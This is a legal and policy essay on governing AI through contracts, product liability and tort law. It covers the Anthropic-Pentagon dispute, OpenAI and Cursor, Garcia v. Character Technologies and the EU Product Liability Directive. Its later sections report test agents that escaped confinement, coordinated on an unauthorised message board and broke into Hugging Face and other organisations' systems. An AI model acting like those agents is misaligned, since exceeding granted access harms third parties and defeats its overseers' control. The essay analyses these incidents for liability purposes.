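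Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute before her concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, and held that openly insisting on contract terms was not such an act. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the Department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for barring contractors from all business with the company.

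Much of the case depended on what Anthropic was technically able to do. Michael first claimed that the company might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" and no access to deployed models (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that many IT suppliers could do the same with an update.

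Anthropic's lack of control over Claude Gov therefore helped the company in court. It also weakened confinement, because nobody at Anthropic could have suspended the model if it had behaved dangerously. A customer like the Pentagon wants proof that its supplier cannot interfere, and a supplier that can prove this has left only the customer able to shut the model down.

The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reached a different result on 25 September, upholding the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. That statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives were irrelevant. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope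 Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought this statute, too, required malice.

According to Steptoe, the majority relied on two incidents. In one, Claude would not answer questions from a government agency's researchers. In the other, Anthropic claimed that its terms ruled out a possible military operation. Lin had described what appear to be the same events more mildly. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had "questioned" a use of Claude in conversation with a software vendor, and Amodei later told the Department that the company did not object to it.

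Both rulings can stand because the statutes differ. The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for confinement because it concerns training. A customer willing to accept the consequences can break a usage policy, but a model trained to refuse a task may refuse it whatever the customer wants. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, the government could seek to exclude almost any commercial model on this ground, provided it also made the other findings the statute requires. Developers could still train their models as they wished, but they would risk losing business from the government and its contractors.

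The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction. Unless the court intervenes, the Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

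The Americans whom the government might have watched had the most at stake in the ban on mass surveillance, but they had no part in the contract. Their closest involvement was a brief supporting Anthropic from two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (*Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae*, 2026). If Michael and Amodei had settled on 4 March by dropping the ban, neither group could have objected in court that Anthropic had given away a protection that belonged to the public.

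### OpenAI and Cursor

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had technical control when it decided in August 2026 to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI. Cursor's users could choose from several companies' models. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, had just bought Cursor for $60 billion.

On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract, and proposed to shut off access on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX.

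OpenAI relied on a clause that let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed hands, and did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. A clause like this lets a supplier act on a suspicion it could not prove in court, which is useful when the supplier worries about what a customer may do with a more capable model. OpenAI was about to release such a model, Astra, and immediately withheld future models from Cursor.

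For the existing models, OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks, for the sake of the software developers who used Cursor. The developers had no say because the supply contract was between OpenAI and Cursor. European law would not have helped them much either. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who decide to leave a provider but don't cover those whose provider stops serving them.

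As a way to confine OpenAI's models, the cut-off had a large gap. According to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), developers could have kept using the models inside Cursor by entering their own API keys, the credentials for buying access directly from OpenAI. OpenAI would have stopped dealing with a company it distrusted, but its models would still have worked in that company's product. IDC, a market research firm, saw the decision as a competitive move that would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI may well have been motivated by both distrust and competition, and an outsider cannot tell how much each mattered.

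OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access. It extended the access on 12 November without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, keeps access to OpenAI's models and also gets Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

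In August OpenAI presented the issue as one of trust in how SpaceX would use its most capable models, but by December SpaceX had those models on terms that the public cannot inspect. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained its change of mind and that almost nothing is known about the new safeguards. It also repeats unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public. The threat of losing access may also have persuaded SpaceX to accept stricter terms, which would be a success for contractual control.

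### Whether contracts govern well enough

Contracts have advantages over legislation as a way of governing AI. A developer can rewrite its usage policy in a day, and it knows more about its model's faults than a legislature does. A developer can also act on a suspicion, as OpenAI did, while a regulator would normally need evidence and a legal ground. If no statute covers a use, the supplier's terms may be the only limit on it.

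The main objection is that suppliers write these terms to protect themselves, and relax them for their most important customers. The Pentagon dispute gives this some support. Anthropic had loosened its policy for the Department before the dispute began, and it offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Hegseth could press it to drop the rest because, as he told Anthropic, he "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a memo to his staff that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the safety measures in that deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

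Anthropic kept its last two terms at considerable cost. It told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. So a supplier will not always give way to its strongest customer. But Anthropic's refusal affected only Claude. The Department could still use another company's model for any lawful purpose, including the two Anthropic had ruled out.

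This also weakens the opposite complaint, that contracts give suppliers too much power. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but a supplier's refusal is a veto only if the customer can't use another supplier, and by his own account the Department had plenty of alternatives. The complaint would be much more serious if one developer's model were far ahead of all the others, since an unelected company could then decide which operations were possible.

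A legislature can remove some of these weaknesses by making a term compulsory. California's AI Transparency Act does this on a small scale by requiring a licence term on labelling. The parties cannot bargain the term away, however much one needs the other's business. A similar statute could require every supplier to forbid a dangerous use, so that a customer would gain nothing by looking for a more permissive supplier. Such a statute would not help a supplier that cannot see how its customer uses the model, as Anthropic could not with Claude Gov, unless it also gave someone the power to inspect.

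## Product or service: what the label does to liability and control

In the United States, whether an AI model counts as a product or a service partly determines what an injured outsider has to prove in a tort suit against its developer. A company that sells a defective product can be strictly liable for the injuries the product causes, however careful the company was, while a service provider is normally liable only for negligence. For example, someone injured when their toaster catches fire has to show that the toaster was defective, but if the fire started after an electrician's repair, they have to show that the electrician was careless.

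Judges justify the difference partly on the grounds that a manufacturer makes many identical items, can test them before sale, and can spread the cost of injuries across buyers through the price. This reasoning fits a hosted model quite well, even though each customer technically buys a service, because the developer tests one set of weights and then serves it to millions of people.

The two kinds of defect that matter most for AI are design defects and failures to warn. A product has a design defect if its design makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. Some US states ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A manufacturer fails to warn if it does not tell users about a danger it should have disclosed. A claimant who already knew of the danger normally loses a failure-to-warn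 claim, because a warning would have changed nothing.

In design cases, strict liability resembles negligence, because asking whether a manufacturer should have chosen a safer design is close to asking whether it took reasonable care. The product label still helps claimants, who can focus on the product itself and do not have to show what the company knew. They can also sue other businesses in the supply chain, such as the maker of a defective component.

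### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became attached to chatbots based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death.

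In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Character.AI was a service and so could not give rise to product liability. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida mostly refused in an order filed on 21 May. At that stage she had to take Garcia's factual allegations as true.

American courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. One court refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books. But a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product in a case about a road accident, because the claim was that the app had distracted the driver and did not concern any idea the app expressed. Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms, which combine software with other people's content, are products.

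Garcia objected to what the chatbots had said to her son, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected to the app's design, which did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters behave like human beings. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

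The same software can therefore be a product for one allegation and not for another. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but the human mannerisms are harder to classify. Garcia alleged that the characters stuttered to seem nervous and used sounds such as "Uhm". These are the company's design choices, but they appear only in the characters' words. Much of designing a language model is shaping what it will say, so later courts may find Conway's distinction hard to apply.

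Lawyers disagreed about how much the judge had decided. The legal news service Mealey's, in *Judge* (2025), reported that a chatbot is a product under Florida law and that its outputs are not protected speech. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* is similarly broad. In *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, described the core issue as whether the underlying language model was a defective product. In *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, Winston & Strawn takes the narrower view that the app is a product only where the defect lies in its design.

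The order supports the narrower view. Conway's ruling on products concerns the app. On speech, she wrote only that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". In a footnote, she added that the chatbot has no speech rights of its own because it is not a person.

The ruling on negligence may matter more for confinement, because negligence applies to services as well as products. Conway noted that a defendant owes this kind of duty only if it is "in a position to control the risk." Character Technologies had no custody of Sewell, but its release of the app allegedly created a foreseeable danger that it could control. On this reasoning, a developer's control over its model helps establish its duty to use that control.

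No appeal court reviewed the order. The trial court refused to certify it for an early appeal, and the parties settled in January 2026, before trial. The order remains one trial judge's view of Florida law, and other judges may follow or ignore it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like Garcia's may prove to be "false hope" for this type of lawsuit.

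### The ChatGPT cases

A larger group of California cases raises the same issue. In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered on 3 February that twelve lawsuits against OpenAI proceed together. The plaintiffs' petition covered eight of them, five brought by the families of people who had died and three by surviving users. All eight concerned GPT-4o and included claims for design defect and failure to warn.

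The petition lists features that allegedly made users dependent on ChatGPT, including human-like mannerisms, constant availability, a memory that stored intimate details, and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with users and flatter them). The plaintiffs present all these as design choices, as they would need to if the court followed *Garcia*.

Murphy decided only that one judge should manage the cases, which OpenAI also wanted. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, despite the title of the proceedings. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

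Even if ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI may have a further argument. The National Law Review suggests that the usual tests for design defects may not suit language models, because no programmer wrote the instruction that produced a particular answer. It quotes Dario Amodei's remark that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. If nobody knows which part of the design caused an answer, it is hard to say which alternative design would have prevented it.

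This argument is weaker when applied to features outside the model. Engineers decided to give ChatGPT a memory, and they could have limited it. A developer can also add a filter that detects dangerous conversations and ends them, without understanding why the model behaved as it did. A plaintiff who proves that such a filter was feasible has identified an alternative design. The product label could thus make a developer liable for leaving out some methods of confinement.

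### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still deciding. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and defines software as a product, whether it is on the customer's device, runs in the cloud or reaches the customer as a service. The directive treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

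The Directive still excludes services as such, and it also excludes information, like the content of an e-book. European courts may therefore face a problem similar to the one in *Garcia*, since a chatbot's dangerous answer could be a sign of defective software or just bad information.

Liability does not depend on fault, but claimants must prove a defect, harm, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable. If proof would be excessively difficult, for example because the claimant would have to explain how an AI system works internally, showing that a defect or causal link is likely can be enough. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

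Several of the rules depend on whether a product is still within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it changes the product, adds components to it, or consents to someone else doing so. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Under the European Union's new rules, they lose this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

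The Directive makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by not supplying updates, although it does not oblige anyone to supply them. The manufacturer is not liable if installation was outside its control, as when an owner ignores an update.

Control also affects the defence that a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For a product still within the manufacturer's control, the relevant period seems to continue after launch. Suppose researchers publish a new way to defeat a model's safety training a year after its release. A developer that still hosts the model could not easily rely on what was known at launch.

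Terms of service cannot limit any of this liability to the injured person. A developer's liability is also not reduced when a third party contributes to the harm, for example by exploiting a security flaw that made the product defective.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model's weights for research would probably qualify. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service might not, because a free product can be commercial under the Directive. A licence that forbids certain uses could also put the exemption in doubt, since the Directive describes open-source licences as giving everyone the freedom to run and change the software. A business that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

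Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved by one day. In September, Baird (2026) counted three states that had finished and twelve more with draft legislation. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, had named the three in August as Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania. Others may have finished shortly before the deadline. The delay matters because a directive binds states, so an injured person generally needs a national law to sue a company.

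The national laws will also differ on some points. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, Finland's draft leaves out the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and Sweden propose to keep it. AI developers have more reason than most manufacturers to care about this defence, because they regularly discover what a model can do only after releasing it.

### One defect in three forms of supply

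Suppose a developer trains a model to operate household devices. In long sessions the model sometimes confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius, and one day it sets a water heater so high that a woman scalds herself in the shower. The model had this flaw from the start, and the developer had tested it with reasonable care. Her claim against the developer depends on whether the model was supplied to her as a product or a service.

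| Form of supply | Who can correct the running model | US claim against the developer | Claim under the EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up downloads the weights and builds them into its home-control app | The start-up | Doubtful | Good, unless the open-source exemption applies |
| The start-up buys access to the hosted model for the same app | The developer | Unsettled | Good |
| The woman uses the developer's own chatbot | The developer | Good if the court follows *Garcia* | Good |

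If the chatbot is the developer's own, the American result depends almost entirely on whether the court calls it a product or a service. The fault has nothing to do with ideas or expression, so under Conway's reasoning the woman could rely on strict liability. If the court called the chatbot a service, she would have to prove negligence, and she would lose because the developer had taken reasonable care. In Europe the developer is the manufacturer.

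When the start-up buys access, the woman can sue the start-up for its app and the developer as the maker of a component. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed a claim of this type against Google, which had allegedly contributed technology to Character.AI and supplied the computing power it needed. A developer that sells standard access is less involved than that, but a component maker can also be liable for a defective component even if it didn't help build the finished product. The developer would argue that it sold a service, but this defence would fail under the Directive, which treats hosted software as a product and lets the woman claim the full amount from either company.

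Downloaded weights are the hardest case. Conway wrote that Google would not be a component supplier merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. Publishing the actual weights comes closer to supplying a component, but American strict liability is aimed at businesses that distribute products commercially, and it does not clearly cover a free file. The Directive does not mention weights. A developer might argue that weights are only information, though a court would probably reject this when the file is a working part of an app.

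The legal position changes if the developer learned of the fault three months before the accident. A developer that hosts the model could have corrected it for everyone, so failing to do so looks negligent whether a US court treats the model as a product or a service. A developer that published the weights can only release a corrected version and urge people to install it. That might defeat a negligence claim, but it would not necessarily help in Europe. The developer is still liable there for the defect in the version it released, and the start-up's failure to install the correction does not reduce that liability.

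### Keeping control or giving it away

Making liability follow control gives a developer reasons to supervise its model more closely. If a faulty update could lead to thousands of claims, the developer will want to test updates before release, watch for problems and keep the ability to withdraw a bad version. The developer is also a sensible party to bear this cost because it can correct every hosted copy at once.

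The same rule could lead a developer to give up control by publishing the weights, handing the model over completely, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, or selling a version that cannot receive updates. The developer would then be less likely to be responsible for defects that arose afterwards. This would be the worse result for confinement, because nobody could correct or withdraw all the copies.

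The Directive limits the protection this escape offers. As in the water heater example, a developer remains liable for defects present at release, unless another defence or the open-source exemption applies. The developer may also still have control in the legal sense, because the ability to supply updates is enough, and a developer that publishes weights can usually publish a corrected set. Courts will have to decide whether that ability counts when the developer cannot make anyone install the correction.

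Hosting is also too profitable for most leading developers to abandon over liability. If a company earns $500 million a year from hosting a model and expects control to add $20 million in claims, it will keep control and spend money to reduce the claims. A small laboratory that earns almost nothing from hosting might give up control to avoid $1 million in claims. Liability is therefore likely to encourage mainly developers with little hosting revenue to give up control, and the open-source exemption already covers some of them. The Directive is too new for there to be evidence either way.

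American negligence law can also penalise a developer for what it knows. Garcia relied on research by Google's own employees into the dangers of its models, and Conway accepted that this could support a claim that Google knew Character.AI was defective. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to commission such research. Courts limit this effect by asking what a reasonable company would have found out. Strict liability addresses it more directly, because a developer that is liable whether or not it knew of a defect gains nothing by failing to look. In this respect, classifying models as products gives developers better reasons to study them than classifying them as services.

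Liability gives a developer little reason to prevent harm that the law does not compensate. Only human beings can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for some property and data used for work. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using a model would have to rely on some other law, as would a company whose servers an escaped model had broken into.

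## Who answers when a model gets out of its confinement

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Product liability would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never sold or released the main model involved, so there was no product on the market to call defective. A claim against OpenAI would have to rest on negligence, on older rules about dangerous things and animals that escape, or on computer crime statutes.

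### The escapes of 2026

OpenAI controlled the test environment in the Hugging Face case. To test how well its models could attack software, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have and relied on keeping them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and messages between agents. The managers who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those messages were. They fixed the faults they had found, and the tests resumed.

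The attack on Hugging Face began around 10 July. Over the next few days the agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later. The agents' activity had escaped as commands sent to other people's machines, but OpenAI still had the main model. OpenAI later added to its first public notice that it had deactivated and encrypted the model (OpenAI, 2026).

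*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at that week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their report therefore gives little independent evidence about the warnings in May and June, which matter most in judging whether OpenAI was careless.

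OpenAI's agents also reached government systems. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, mentions that an agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California alleges OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

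OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. The test environment belonged to Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. One model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.

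Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. OpenAI reported on 4 August that its models had also reached the internet from Irregular's environment, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a separate problem in its own tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*.

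ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as the developers affected. It notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer, but that does not show that a Google model escaped. ITPro is also wrong to trace every incident to Irregular, since the Hugging Face attack started in OpenAI's own environment.

### The lawsuits so far

Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI by the end of September. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a statement that OpenAI published with its first notice. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), said his organisation went ahead because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing.

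LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, seeking a court order against further unauthorised access but no damages. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and claims that the incident forced it to divert work and resources. A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property, but the California Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending staff time to counter a threat to its mission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

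On 16 November California became the first state to sue over the attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public safety. He can sue even if no victim is willing to. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found.

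Bonta asks for penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, but the court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. Even so, the more important requests are for the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct and for an order changing how OpenAI tests its models. In Florida, the attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

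### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind that the law compensates.

OpenAI would find it hard to deny that it owed a duty of care. It chose the test, decided which safeguards to leave off and could stop the model at any time, so it controlled the risk in the sense that mattered in *Garcia*. An Ohio bill would create a statutory duty to supervise AI, but ordinary negligence law can probably apply to a developer that sets a hacking model to work.

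American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it would have lowered the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that having staff watch a test as it runs would cost $500,000 and cut the chance of a $20 million break-in from 10% to 2%. The precaution would save 0.08 × $20 million, or $1.6 million, on average, and a developer that left it out would be careless.

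OpenAI's findings make the case for carelessness fairly strong. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges in a heading that the guardrails on its public systems would have detected the incident as unsafe. Those guardrails already existed, so citing them is different from citing improvements the defendant made after an accident, which American courts do not normally accept as proof of carelessness because that would discourage repairs. OpenAI explains that it deliberately left its safeguards off because they would have prevented it from measuring what the models could do. This is a good reason to leave off a filter that blocks an agent's actions, but not to go without an alarm that alerts staff.

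The dispute over foreseeability is about how much OpenAI had to foresee. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI could answer that the agents exploited software flaws nobody knew about. But courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted how it would happen. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to break into computers, so a real break-in was not a far-fetched result.

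The agents also exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security. Those weaknesses would be relevant to causation, and a court could reduce the damages Hugging Face recovers if the company had been careless.

Hugging Face's most serious difficulty would be that American courts generally refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss, with some exceptions, and most of the cost of a break-in is staff time, investigation and repair. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its servers. If the agents had shut down a hospital's ventilators, the injured patients would not face this problem, even though OpenAI would have been equally careless.

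### Dangerous things that escape

Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old shafts into a neighbour's mine. Although only the contractors had been careless, the House of Lords held the mill owner liable because he had brought something dangerous onto his land and it had escaped.

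English courts have since narrowed the rule. The defendant must have kept something exceptionally dangerous as part of an extraordinary use of the land. That thing must have escaped to a place outside the defendant's control and caused foreseeable damage to the claimant's land or interest in land.

A court might well accept that a model with strong hacking skills and few safeguards is exceptionally dangerous, and that running one is an extraordinary use of a building. Proving that the model escaped would be harder. In *Stannard v Gore* (2012), a fire among stored tyres spread to the building next door, and the Court of Appeal refused to apply the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, partly because the tyres themselves had not escaped. If the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines and only commands got out, an English court could reject Hugging Face's claim for the same reason. The claim would probably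 fail anyway because private data and server credentials are not land.

Australia no longer has a separate *Rylands* rule because its High Court absorbed it into negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994). The Australian government therefore could not rely on the rule in a claim over the Medicare portal.

The American version of the rule covers abnormally dangerous activities and does not require damage to land. The standard example is blasting with explosives. To decide whether an activity qualifies, many courts weigh six factors: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether the location suits it, and how valuable it is to the community. The rule is usually stated as covering physical harm to people or property, so Hugging Face would again have to show that altering its servers counts as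 physical harm.

Location hardly matters when a model can reach machines anywhere through a network. Few companies test frontier models for hacking skills without safeguards, and the harm from such tests could be severe. But the tests also have public value, because developers must measure a model's ability to attack computers before they can choose suitable safeguards for its release.

The decisive factor is probably whether care could have removed the risk. The evidence that OpenAI's ordinary guardrails would have detected the attack helps Hugging Face prove negligence, but it also weakens the case for strict liability because it suggests that careful testing is safe enough. A victim would have the best case for strict liability after an escape that no known precaution could have prevented.

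A good argument for strict liability is that outsiders struggle to prove carelessness. OpenAI held nearly all the evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and the outside investigators depended on OpenAI for access. Strict liability would also make a developer consider how many dangerous tests to run, as well as how carefully to run each one. But a developer might respond by testing less and releasing the same models while knowing less about them.

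### Animals and their keepers

A keeper's liability for animals depends on the type of animal. At common law, someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for the injuries it inflicts, because tigers are dangerous by nature. A dog's keeper is strictly liable only if they knew that this dog had a dangerous tendency, though many American states have replaced this rule for dog bites with stricter statutes. England has similar rules in the Animals Act 1971.

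No court is likely to read a statute on animals as covering software, so a judge or legislature would have to extend the principle. OpenAI would clearly be the keeper, since it owned and possessed the model. If a court treated frontier models the way the law treats tigers, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI knew this particular model was dangerous.

If the court treated the models like dogs, the result would depend on what OpenAI knew. Its staff had seen unauthorised internet access in May, but an owner who knows that a dog climbs fences doesn't necessarily know that it bites. OpenAI found only in its later review that attempts to probe forbidden parts of its systems had increased during training. The comparison with a guard dog is worse for OpenAI, because an owner who has a dog practise attacking people can't easily claim surprise when it attacks somebody outside the exercise.

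Under the English Act, the last keeper of an escaped animal remains responsible for it until somebody else becomes its keeper. Some American authority holds that the former keeper of a native wild animal is no longer responsible once the animal has returned to its natural state. The English rule would suit AI better, because somebody is always responsible. Under Fagan's proposal for untraceable systems, by contrast, a rogue agent in the cloud has no owner until somebody captures it.

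### The canine framework

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center use the comparison with animals to classify AI systems on two scales. The first is how dangerous a system is, which depends partly on what it can reach. Access to money, for example, makes an agent much more dangerous. The second is how "domesticated" a system is, meaning how closely it is tied to a person or company that can control it and answer for it. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, an interview with Weinstock, gives an example of each of the four resulting types.

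| Type | Danger | Responsible owner | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A chatbot that offered an Air Canada customer a discount the airline did not want to honour |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A military AI system |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet |

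Each type calls for a different response. The owner of a Pomeranian pays for the occasional bite, while the owner of a pit bull also needs closer regulation. In medieval England, which inspired the scheme, people tolerated foxes and exterminated wolves. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* notes that the scheme's three proponents do not necessarily want to eliminate AI wolves, but want regulation that keeps dangerous, ownerless agents away from anything they could damage.

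Under this scheme, a confined frontier model is a pit bull, because its developer is easy to identify and can switch it off. The agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to belong in the same category, although Harvard Magazine discusses the attack under wolves, as one version of a future in which autonomous agents act without meaningful oversight. OpenAI lost control of its agents for days, but it still owned the model and had started the test, and two sets of plaintiffs have named it as a defendant.

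The classification is confusing because the second scale combines control and answerability. These normally go together, but after an escape a developer can remain answerable for a model it no longer controls. If losing control turned the model from a pit bull into a wolf, the developer would become less responsible at the moment its confinement failed. Only answerability should count in deciding who pays, but control matters more in stopping an attack, and the victim can treat the agents as wolves without first finding out who owns them.

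Some escapes could still change a model's type. A thief who copies the weights becomes the keeper of that copy, but if nobody can find the thief, the copy counts as a wolf. Weinstock also imagines thousands of layers of agents giving each other tasks until nobody can trace the harm to a person. He compares agents that keep running after their owners forget them to stray dogs.

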